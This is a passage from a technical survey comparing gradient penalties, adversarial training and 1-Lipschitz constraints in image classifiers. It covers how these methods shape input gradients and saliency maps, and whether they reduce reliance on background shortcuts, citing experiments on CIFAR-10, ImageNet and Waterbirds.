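A smaller gradient could just mean smaller scores, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also looked at where in the image the gradients were large. They made a saliency map for each image by taking the gradient of the target class's logit and keeping the largest absolute value across the three color channels at each pixel. They then compared each map with the image's edge strength, which is how sharply brightness changes at each pixel.

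In the ordinary network, the correlation between log saliency and log edge strength was −0.45, so the gradients tended to be larger in flat regions. In both the penalized and the adversarially trained network, the correlation was +0.56. Multiplying the logits by a constant adds the same amount to every pixel's log saliency, which can't change the correlation. So both methods must have done more than rescale the logits, and by this measure they changed the network in nearly the same way.

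The measure includes every edge in the image, so a network that relied on the outlines of trees behind a bird could score as well as one that relied on the outline of the bird.

### Training gradients to follow edges

To test whether edge-following gradients are only a by-product of robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align its gradients with image edges, without penalizing gradient size. For each image, they picked a class at random, favoring classes with higher predicted probability. They then rewarded high cosine similarity, which compares only direction, between that class's logit gradient and a map of edge strength. The network reached 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, where the latter was about 62% of what adversarial training achieved.

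They take this as evidence that gradients resembling the image cause robustness. But two variants of the method failed. Training the network to align its loss gradient with edges made no progress. Training it to align its saliency map with edges produced maps that followed the edges, but the network was not robust. Saliency ignores the gradient's sign, and the network had learned gradients that switched rapidly between positive and negative from pixel to pixel.

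The second failure suggests that the method that worked may have depended more on smoothness than on the edges themselves. An edge-strength map is never negative and varies fairly smoothly, so matching it forces the gradients at neighboring pixels to have similar signs. Aligning gradients with an equally smooth map unrelated to edges would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control. The training must also have reduced sensitivity indirectly, because a network can't keep its answers under perturbations of this size unless its slopes are small compared with its margins.

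### What the two methods share at small budgets

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason for the similarity. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained on two classes with weight decay and a close variant of adversarial training. As the budget shrinks, and the amount of data and the network's width grow fast enough, the best-fitting networks approach classifiers with the lowest possible loss. Among these, they approach the ones that minimize

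average of ‖∇f‖_q + α × complexity

Here f is the network's output, and the q-norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Complexity measures how large the weights must be to represent f, and α is the limit of the ratio of weight decay to attack budget.

In this limit, gradient size matters only when choosing between equally accurate solutions. A very small budget therefore wouldn't make the network swap a perfectly predictive core feature for a larger-scale shortcut that is sometimes wrong, as a strong penalty did in the linear example. But if both features predicted the labels perfectly, the gradient term would favor the one with the larger scale.

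The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or budgets of a practical size, and it assumes that training finds the best solution. The variant is identical to standard adversarial training only for certain losses. Lunk and colleagues expect a similar result for the standard method, with the gradient of the loss replacing the gradient of the output.

The experiments used deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training made gradients much smaller and put more of their entries below a fixed threshold, even with small budgets that barely reduced accuracy. Shrinking every entry equally would also put more of them below the threshold, so this alone doesn't show a change in direction. Hoyer sparsity is more informative because it depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, which rescaling doesn't change. Hoyer sparsity rose with the budget when the attack limited the change to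 each pixel, but not when the budget was Euclidean. This fits the linear analysis, in which only the L1 penalty made the model ignore the smaller feature.

### Differences that remain

At practical budgets, the penalty and adversarial training don't give identical networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found three differences.

First, on clean images that the networks misclassify, the adversarially trained network almost always has large loss gradients, while the penalized network often has small ones. The loss gradient equals (p − y)ᵀJ, and p − y can't be close to zero when the answer is wrong. A small gradient therefore means the relevant differences between logits hardly respond to small changes in the input. The penalty seems to have flattened the network even around some images it gets wrong.

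Adversarial training also produces many more gradient entries very close to zero, almost all of them in the green channel. The researchers wondered whether this had to do with how cameras record green, but could not test this without the cameras' raw data. Doubling the penalty on green slightly reduced both clean accuracy and robustness, so the difference doesn't seem to explain why adversarial training produces more robust networks.

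The largest practical difference is in robustness to larger perturbations. The advantage of adversarial training grew with the maximum perturbation size, although it stayed below 10 percentage points up to 32/255. On clean images, the penalized and adversarially trained networks had the same average gradient length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, and nearly the same curvature relative to gradient size. But when the researchers moved images toward an adversarial perturbation, the gradient and curvature increased faster in the penalized network. This is expected because the penalty applies only to slopes at the training images, while adversarial training also covers points around them.

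*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) similarly reports that, on MNIST, a penalty that computes no input gradients matches adversarial training for small Euclidean perturbations but is weaker for larger ones.

### Lipschitz constraints with a transport loss

A Lipschitz constraint limits slopes everywhere, so it doesn't have the problem of flattening only the training points. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combine a Lipschitz constant of 1 with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. For two classes labeled y = ±1, training minimizes

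average f on the negative class − average f on the positive class + λ × average of max(0, m − y f(x))

The first two terms push the average scores of the classes apart. Because the slope can't exceed 1, the largest possible gap equals the smallest average distance images must move to turn one class's distribution into the other's. The last term is a hinge loss, which penalizes scores that are on the wrong side of zero or less than m from it.

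The cheapest way of moving the images pairs each one with a partner in the other class. For the best possible f, the scores of two partners differ by exactly the distance between them. The score must therefore change at the maximum rate along the whole straight line from one to the other, so the gradient points along that line. If the classes are also far enough apart compared with m, the point

x − f(x)∇f(x)

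lies exactly on the decision boundary and is the nearest point at which the answer can change. A trained network only approximates this ideal solution.

The pairing depends only on distance, not on what the features mean. Suppose bird type and background always agree, and the background feature has three times the scale of the bird feature. A waterbird on water at (1, 3) is then paired with a landbird on land at (−1, −3). The gradient points in the direction (1, 3), and the background accounts for 90% of the difference in score. A model whose gradient provably points toward the other class can therefore still rely mostly on a shortcut.

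Serrurier and colleagues also compared saliency maps with maps of the parts of ImageNet photographs that people had marked as important for recognizing the object. They measured the rank correlation between the two kinds of map and divided it by how well people agreed with each other.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
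| ResNet-50 trained to match human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz, transport loss | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger 1-Lipschitz, transport loss | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The constrained networks agreed with people more than a network trained specifically for that purpose did, but they were considerably less accurate. Adversarial training made no difference to agreement. This might mean that the two methods have different effects, but the adversarially trained network probably used a small perturbation budget, because it was almost as accurate as the ordinary one. By comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues evaluated had a clean accuracy of only 64.0%.

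On a simpler task, adversarial training and a 1-Lipschitz constraint with the transport loss gave almost the same result. Each image contained a digit and a separate block that carried no information about the label. Of the 20% of pixels with the largest gradients, 47.5% were in the uninformative block for an ordinary network, 16.7% for the adversarially trained network and 16.8% for the 1-Lipschitz network.

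### The constraint or the loss?

In the human-agreement study, the ordinary networks lacked the constraint, but they also used different activation functions and a cross-entropy loss instead of the transport loss. We therefore can't tell from the results which difference mattered. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes the constrained networks as naturally aligned with human attention, but it too combines the constraint with the transport loss.

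An earlier experiment comes closer to separating them. In *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Three of the networks had the same Lipschitz constraint but different losses. The table gives their accuracy under two attacks that changed each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 5, and describes the smallest changes that brought an image to the decision boundary.

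| Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack | Appearance of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 98.0% | 61.4% | 13.2% | Barely visible |
| 1-Lipschitz, hinge loss | 97.2% | 34.9% | 29.5% | Visible but hard to interpret |
| 1-Lipschitz, logistic loss | 94.5% | 48.0% | 32.8% | Visible but hard to interpret |
| 1-Lipschitz, transport loss | 96.1% | 69.8% | 56.4% | Concentrated around the eyes and nose |

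With the transport loss, attacks tended to erase glasses from people who wore them and add marks around the eyes of people who didn't. The Lipschitz constraint alone did not produce this effect, so the loss seems to matter. The loss also needs the constraint, because an unconstrained network could widen the gap between the average scores without limit by scaling them up.

The evidence is limited to one task and a visual judgment of the images. Béthune and colleagues later showed that the temperature of the logistic loss strongly affects what a 1-Lipschitz network learns, so a different temperature might have narrowed the difference. The adversarially trained network is also a poor standard for comparison because it did so badly against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

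### Reliance on conflict cases

None of these experiments altered a core feature or a shortcut on its own, or reported accuracy on images where the two pointed to different labels. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that their networks' agreement with people makes them less prone to spurious correlations. This is plausible, but a gradient map shows only which small changes matter, and replacing a bird's background is a very large change. The block experiment doesn't test this either, because a block that carries no information about the label can't serve as a shortcut. Lunk and colleagues likewise measured accuracy, robustness and gradients in their 2026 work.

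Penalized and constrained networks may differ on conflict cases because the two methods measure input changes differently. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues matched their penalty to a limit on the change in each pixel, while the transport networks limit slopes in Euclidean distance. In a linear model, a Euclidean limit gives more weight to features that cover many pixels, such as backgrounds. The constrained networks could therefore rely more on backgrounds than the penalized ones, even if both have gradients that trace the bird's outline. Training networks with each method on the same bird photographs and measuring their accuracy on landbirds over water would test this.

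## Why do the gradients of smoother networks look like the objects in the image?

An ordinary classifier's input gradient looks mostly like noise to a person. After adversarial training, or other training that reduces sensitivity, the gradient often shows recognizable parts of the object being classified. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. The leading explanation is that the network has mostly stopped responding to changes that real images never show. This doesn't imply that the network now uses the right features, since it could ignore those changes and still classify birds by their backgrounds.

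### Drawing with a classifier

Tsipras and colleagues noticed the effect in 2018, when they plotted loss gradients pixel by pixel. In adversarially trained networks, the gradients followed edges and other details that people would consider relevant. If you change an image a lot in the direction that raises such a network's score for one class, the image starts to look like that class. Doing the same with an ordinary network only makes the image grainy.

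Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether gradients resemble objects only after adversarial training. They applied randomized smoothing to an ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise but not adversarially. Over 300 steps, they changed each image to raise the logit of a chosen class, averaging the logit's gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images resembled the chosen class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network. Strong noise tended to produce a single coherent object, and weak noise produced scattered parts.

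Some of this could come from the averaging rather than from anything the network learned. Images made with one noisy copy per step were only slightly less developed, but the noise varied from step to step, so it would largely have averaged out over the run.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the effect to generate and edit images. To generate an image of a class, they drew a random starting image from a normal distribution fitted to that class, then used PGD to lower the classifier's loss for the class. To fill in a missing region, they lowered the same loss while penalizing changes to the rest of the image. Variants of the method enlarged small images and turned sketches into realistic pictures.

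On ImageNet, the generated images got an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is high when a separate classifier gives the images confident and varied labels. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, the generated images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too and so raise the scoring classifier's confidence. The network that generated the images was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so a network can generate convincing objects without being good at recognizing them.

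### Directions that real images never take

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the geometry of images. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which it treats as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving a realistic image in an on-manifold direction produces another realistic image, for example by turning a bird's head slightly. Moving it in an off-manifold direction makes it less realistic, for example by adding static.

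The toy bird network can illustrate this if it has a third input, x₃, for the strength of a pattern that never occurs in real photographs. Suppose the score is now

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3x₁ + max(0, 4x₂) + 5x₃

In every real photograph x₃ is zero, so the network gives the same answers as before. But for a waterbird on water, the output gradient is (3, 4, 5), and half of its squared length (25 out of 50) is off the manifold.

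Srinivas and colleagues prove that this share also measures the network's relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise. For small Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every input, the average squared change in the output is σ²‖∇f‖². For noise only in off-manifold directions, the same formula applies to the off-manifold part of the gradient. In this example, the two averages are 50σ² and 25σ², so off-manifold noise again accounts for half. For small noise, a network's gradients therefore lie close to the manifold exactly when its output responds relatively little to off-manifold noise. For larger noise, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves.

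The theorem shows that two descriptions of a network are equivalent. It doesn't explain why a sensitivity penalty would produce a network that fits them, since the penalty penalizes sensitivity equally in every input direction.

### Why a uniform penalty acts unevenly

The explanation for that comes from the rest of the training objective. The on-manifold and off-manifold parts of a gradient are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and a gradient penalty splits into two terms:

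L + λ‖∇f on the manifold‖² + λ‖∇f off the manifold‖²

The network needs some slope along the manifold to give different classes different scores, so reducing that slope too far raises the loss L. Because the training images all lie on the manifold, reducing the off-manifold slope doesn't affect the loss on any of them, so even a weak penalty can remove it.

In the toy network, x₃ is zero in every training image, so without a penalty its weight would stay at its starting value. The penalty can reduce that weight to zero without changing how well the network fits the training images. This changes the output gradient for the waterbird on water from (3, 4, 5) to (3, 4, 0), and the shortest step that changes the answer grows from 0.99 to 1.41. Both robustness and gradient direction have improved, and neither improvement comes from rescaling. Yet the network gives every real photograph the same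 score as before, and it still classifies a landbird over water as a waterbird.

The argument is exact for linear models. Ridge regression's weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if those inputs lie in a subspace, the weights lie in it too. A deep network usually can't adjust its on-manifold and off-manifold slopes separately, because the same weights affect both. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks and rely on experiments.

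### Signal and distractor

An image's background is part of the manifold, so the argument so far doesn't explain why aligned gradients would show the object more than its surroundings. To explain this, Srinivas and colleagues divide each image's pixels into two sets, the signal and the distractor. The distractor's content is statistically independent of the label, and the signal is everything else. If cats and dogs appear equally often in every kind of setting, the animal is the signal and the setting is the distractor.

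They then consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one, which knows the true probability of every image in every class. With equally common classes, its input gradient is

∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

where the sum runs over all classes j. The distractor's contribution to ∇log p(x | j) is the same for every class. The probabilities p(j | x) add up to 1, so subtracting the sum removes that contribution completely. The best classifier's gradient is therefore zero on the distractor and lies entirely on the signal. The paper conjectures that gradients look aligned to people exactly when they have this property.

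Some datasets have no distractor. In an ordinary image of a handwritten digit, everything is signal, and when a dataset has many varied classes, the background usually carries some information about the label. In those cases, even the perfect classifier's gradients would not single out the object.

### Three regimes

To test the explanation on CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with gradient penalties, with Gaussian noise, with a penalty on output changes under noise, and with adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

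They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. This gave 128 on-manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072. They projected random noise onto either these directions or the remaining ones, and compared how noise of equal size affected the network's output.

To measure alignment, they compared the network's logit gradients with the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of an image. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, using the direction from a noisy image toward the model's denoised version of it. For the comparison, they used a standard measure of how similar two images look to people.

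| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, and at first above on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still fairly high | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive robustness | Very low | Falling | Drops steeply | Less similar again |

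The methods followed the same course as their strength increased, which supports the idea that reduced sensitivity in general produces the alignment. The steep loss of accuracy began when on-manifold sensitivity started to fall, as expected from the argument about the training objective. On ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with small images, alignment also rose and then fell as adversarial training got stronger. The excessive regime suggests that a network can become too insensitive, which a later section covers.

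The estimated manifold is fairly crude, because an autoencoder that keeps 128 numbers probably discards faint, fine patterns even if they help predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling experiments showed that some barely visible perturbations contain such patterns, but here many of them would count as off-manifold noise. It is therefore unclear from the measurements whether a penalty removed useless sensitivity, as in the toy network, or faint features that the network had been using.

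The researchers also tested the distinction between signal and distractor on images that contained a handwritten digit with the letter "A" above or below it. The letter was the same in every image, so it carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network was already more sensitive to noise on the digit than to noise on the letter, and adversarial training made this difference much larger. The theory predicts this result for a distractor, but the experiment didn't test shortcuts, because a network can't use an uninformative letter as one.

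### Training for aligned gradients

If reduced sensitivity produces aligned gradients, does training for aligned gradients reduce sensitivity? Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by minimizing

cross-entropy + λ Σ (1 − cosine similarity of ∇f_c and g_c)

where the sum runs over the classes c, f_c is the logit of class c, and g_c is a target gradient. The second term doesn't penalize large gradients directly, and the networks trained only on unperturbed images.

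Nobody knows the correct gradients, so the researchers tried four kinds of target. Three pointed from the current image toward a representative of class c: an arbitrary image from the class, the average image of the class, or the most similar image in a sample from the class. The fourth was a diffusion model's score for class c minus its score for images in general, which estimates ∇log p(c | x).

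| Training, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack, length 0.5 | AutoAttack, 8/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Toward one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Toward the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Toward the nearest image of the class | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion target | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
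| Adversarial, per-pixel budget | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Every target gave substantial robustness, and a larger λ improved both gradient alignment and robustness. The diffusion target beat adversarial training in some settings. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it reached 65.96% accuracy under Euclidean attacks, versus about 46% for adversarial training. Adding the same alignment term to TRADES on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under Euclidean attacks from 57.41% to 62.66%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later got a weaker form of the same result with image edges as the target.

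These results show that alignment and robustness tend to produce each other, but they are weak evidence that meaningful features cause the robustness. Training gradients to align with arbitrary photographs raised accuracy under Euclidean attacks from zero to almost 47%. A single photograph of a truck is a poor guide to the features that define trucks, and its background influences the target as much as the truck does.

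As with the edge maps, a simpler explanation is that the targets vary smoothly. If r_c is the representative image of class c, the target is r_c − x. The targets for classes a and b then differ by r_a − r_b, which is the same at every image when the representatives are fixed. A network that matched the targets in both length and direction would compare any two classes linearly, without the abrupt local changes that small attacks exploit.

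Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, because the content of the target mattered a great deal for vision transformers. Their accuracy under Euclidean attacks was 14% to 15% with the three simple targets and 61.02% with the diffusion target.

### When gradients change but the decision doesn't

Many methods for explaining a network's decisions assume that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer, because those networks' gradients tend to follow the manifold of natural images.

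Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of each image by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, setting the rest to zero.
3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

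For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative when k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive and grew with the perturbation budget.

This test shows which pixels contain information about the label, but not which ones the original network used, because new networks classify the images. If a background predicts the label well, a network that relies on the background will do well on this test.

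Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset in which they knew what a network had to use. Each image had two blocks, stacked in random order, with a handwritten 0 or 1 that determined the label in one and a fixed pattern in the other. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the fixed pattern almost never changed a prediction, so both kinds of network based their decisions on the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

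An ordinary network's gradient also highlights places where the digit could have been, because the digit appears there in other images. The researchers call this effect feature leakage. When they always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only that block.

A simplified version of the dataset helps show why adversarial training has this effect. Each example has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are zero. An ordinary network can add up the first five inputs, which gives it the same gradient on all five. But an adversary that can change each input by 0.35 can shift the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse the answer. A network that ignores any value up to 0.35 in size is safe from this attack. Its gradient is zero on the four inactive inputs and highlights only the active one, as Shah and colleagues found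 in the adversarially trained network.

Over the whole dataset, both networks use the same five inputs and give the same answers. Their gradients look different only because one network responds to faint traces of a feature and the other responds only to a strong one. Clearer gradients after a penalty can therefore reflect a change in thresholds, even if the network still relies on the same features.

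### Changing the gradients without changing the predictions

The gradient of a single logit can be even less informative. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged, but it adds ∇g to each logit's gradient.

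In the original two-output bird network, the waterbird logit's gradient for a waterbird on water is (3, 4), and the landbird logit's is (−3, −4). Adding −4x₂ to both logits changes the gradients to (3, 0) and (−3, −8). A map of the waterbird logit's gradient would now show only the bird, although the network still misclassifies the landbird over water. The difference between the two gradients is still (6, 8), so comparing them would reveal the background's influence.

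Loss gradients don't have this weakness. They equal (p − y)ᵀJ, and because the entries of p − y add up to zero, any component shared by all rows of J cancels out. But a ripple that barely changes the loss can still have steep slopes. Adding a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and an angular frequency of 10,000 to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by 10. A sensitivity penalty discourages such ripples, so loss gradients are probably more reliable in penalized networks than in ordinary ones.

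Logit gradients can take almost any form, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why they often look meaningful. They suggest that a classifier's logits also roughly model how probable an image is within each class, which would make a logit's gradient an estimate of the score (the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image). They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training one network with a term that matched its logit gradients to the score and another with a term that did roughly the opposite. They then generated images by following each network's gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognized the intended class.

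| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Matching the score | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposing the match | 74.87% | 16.40% |

Recognition rates for the generated images ranged from 16% to 80%, while accuracy stayed within six percentage points. Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why the gradient penalty did better than the term designed to match the score.

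In another experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a gradient map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy the ordinary network kept. Maps from the network trained with the gradient penalty identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own maps did. A clean-looking map may therefore describe the images more than the network it came from. They advise against using logit gradients to explain a classifier's decisions. For people who must use them, they recommend networks trained with a gradient penalty or score matching.

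The same problem affects some of the evidence for the three regimes. For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Srinivas and colleagues added up the gradients of all ten logits. Adding the right g(x) to every logit can give their sum any value without changing the predictions. They found the same pattern using only the predicted class's logit, but that gradient also includes the gradient of the shared term. The measurements of on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity are more convincing, because the paper defines the network's output as probabilities, which a shared term can't change.

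### A predictive background counts as signal

Even a perfect gradient map would not rule out a shortcut. In the theory of signal and distractor, the distractor must be independent of the label. If most waterbirds in the training data are on water, the background is not independent of the label, so it counts as signal.

For example, suppose the bird feature and the background feature each follow a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1, and are independent once the label is known. The best possible classifier has log-odds of 2x₁ + 2x₂, so its gradient is (2, 2), which weights the bird and the background equally. If the background's mean were zero in both classes, the gradient would be (2, 0). A network in the Bayes-aligned regime should therefore use the background whenever it is informative in training. In this theory, "optimal" means optimal on the training distribution, and a shortcut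 fails only when that distribution changes.

Santurkar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used the gradients to turn one animal into the other. The method had trouble with networks trained adversarially against per-pixel perturbations, because those networks relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. The researchers attribute this reliance to the simplicity of the task and suggest using richer datasets.

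The paper's successful translations between horses and zebras came from networks trained with a Euclidean budget. The linear analysis predicts the reverse, since a Euclidean budget should favor large backgrounds more than a per-pixel budget does. The paper reports the problem only in a footnote with example images, and the two budgets may not have been equally strict, so the comparison is weak evidence about the choice of norm. But the footnote does show that an adversarially trained network can still rely on the background.

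## Does penalizing sensitivity stop a network from relying on shortcuts?

Lowering a network's sensitivity doesn't generally stop it from relying on shortcuts. In ImageNet classifiers, adversarial training with perturbations of limited Euclidean size tends to increase reliance on backgrounds. Gradient penalties work better when people supply extra information, either by marking which parts of the input are irrelevant or by choosing among several trained models. Changing the loss or the learning rate can also reduce reliance on shortcuts, without a penalty on input gradients.

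### Why an attacker makes shortcuts useful

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) study a linear model that predicts a number Y from normally distributed inputs. Y depends only on the core features and noise. The shortcuts correlate with the core features but add no further information about Y, so ordinary training on enough data gives the shortcuts no weight.

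Adversarial training instead minimizes the average squared error under attack. With weight vector θ and a budget of ε in the p-norm, the attacker can increase the size of any error by exactly ε‖θ‖_q, where q is the dual of p. Averaging over the data gives their theorem:

average loss = (1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ² is the model's average squared error without an attack. When ε is zero, the expression equals σ², so the norm term is the only reason to use a shortcut.

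Moayeri and colleagues explain the result as a game between the model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, the attacker uses the entire budget to perturb them, which leaves the shortcuts intact and therefore useful. The reverse holds if the model uses only shortcuts. The model's best response is to use both, and it relies proportionally more on shortcuts as the budget grows.

For example, suppose a core feature and a shortcut almost always agree. The model can base its prediction entirely on the core feature or half on each feature, with nearly the same accuracy on clean data. The table gives the furthest an attack can move the prediction.

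| Limit on the attack | Core feature only | Half from each, equal scales | Half from each, shortcut with three times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (total change) | ε | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| L2 (Euclidean length) | ε | 0.71ε | 0.53ε |
| L∞ (largest change to any input) | ε | ε | 0.67ε |

An L1 or L2 attacker has to divide one limit on the total change between the shortcut and the core feature, so relying on both always helps the model. An L∞ attacker has a separate limit for each input, so it can change the shortcut without reducing how much it can change the core feature. Using the shortcut then helps only if its scale is larger than the core feature's, because it then needs less weight to make the same contribution.

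The formula gives an exact condition for one core feature with scale 1 and one shortcut with scale s. If their correlation is r, an L∞ attack can make the shortcut worth using only if rs is greater than 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the shortcut's scale must be more than 1.25 times the core feature's. Under L1 or L2, any positive correlation is enough, however small the budget. The shortcut doesn't necessarily dominate, though. In the ridge regression examples, the better predictor remained dominant whenever the scales were equal.

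Simulations with two core features and three shortcuts agreed with this. Under L1 and L2, the shortcuts' share of the squared weights rose with the budget. With large L1 budgets, this share leveled off at the fraction of features that were shortcuts, because the dual norm then penalizes only the largest weight and so favors equal weights. Under L∞, the model ignored the shortcuts until the researchers scaled the shortcuts up. When the researchers disturbed the correlations between shortcuts and core features, performance fell more for adversarially trained models with access to shortcuts than for models restricted to core features.

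The theory assumes that core features and shortcuts are in separate parts of the input. This is roughly true of a bird and its background, but not of a bird's shape and color. The theory also assumes unlimited training data, so it leaves out memorization.

### Backgrounds in twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested whether this happens in deep networks, using 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Each of two architectures, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, was trained separately with five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

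Their most direct test used ImageNet-9, a dataset of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, with the objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, each background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random image. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the pasting shouldn't account for the gap.

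On ImageNet-9, nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten L∞ networks had larger background gaps than the ordinary networks. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Five out of ten is what we would expect by chance, so these results are good evidence that L2 training increases reliance on backgrounds, but not that L∞ training does.

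On Waterbirds, the researchers froze each network and trained only a new last layer, using data in which 95% of the birds had matching backgrounds. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when bird and background disagreed. This suggests that adversarial training makes backgrounds easier to use, relative to birds, in a network's features. The adversarial training was done on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show what adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would do. A last layer trained on balanced data might also use the same features differently, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

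The researchers also added noise to either the object or the background and compared the losses in accuracy. On RIVAL10, a dataset with ten broad classes, robust networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background under both norms. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this happened only under L2. The researchers conjecture that backgrounds differ less between a thousand similar classes than between ten broad ones, so the shortcuts have a smaller scale. This explanation fits the theorem, but measuring those scales would be a stronger test.

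Two further datasets help separate the effect of background changes from that of general image damage. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions to both objects and backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photos of household objects that people took at home, often in unusual places and positions. Adversarially trained networks did worse than ordinary ones on both datasets and on ImageNet itself. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the same for all networks, but the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained ones. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that no longer work on ObjectNet. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so the adversarially trained networks might have had more trouble with unusual poses.

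### Is lower accuracy the real cause?

Adversarial training greatly reduces clean accuracy, which complicates these comparisons. ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.8% to 56.1% with the largest L2 budget. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) cites an earlier finding that more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds. A less accurate network might therefore rely more on backgrounds, regardless of what reduced its accuracy.

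Comparing the two norms helps to separate these explanations. The L2 and L∞ networks have similar accuracies at corresponding budgets, for example 56.1% and 54.5% for the most robust ResNet-50s. If low accuracy were the whole cause, their background gaps should also be similar, but the L2 networks' gaps were generally larger. The norm therefore seems to matter in the way the theorem predicts. It is unclear how much of the increase in the gap over ordinary networks comes from lower accuracy. Testing ordinary networks weakened to the same accuracy, perhaps by training on fewer images, could help show this.

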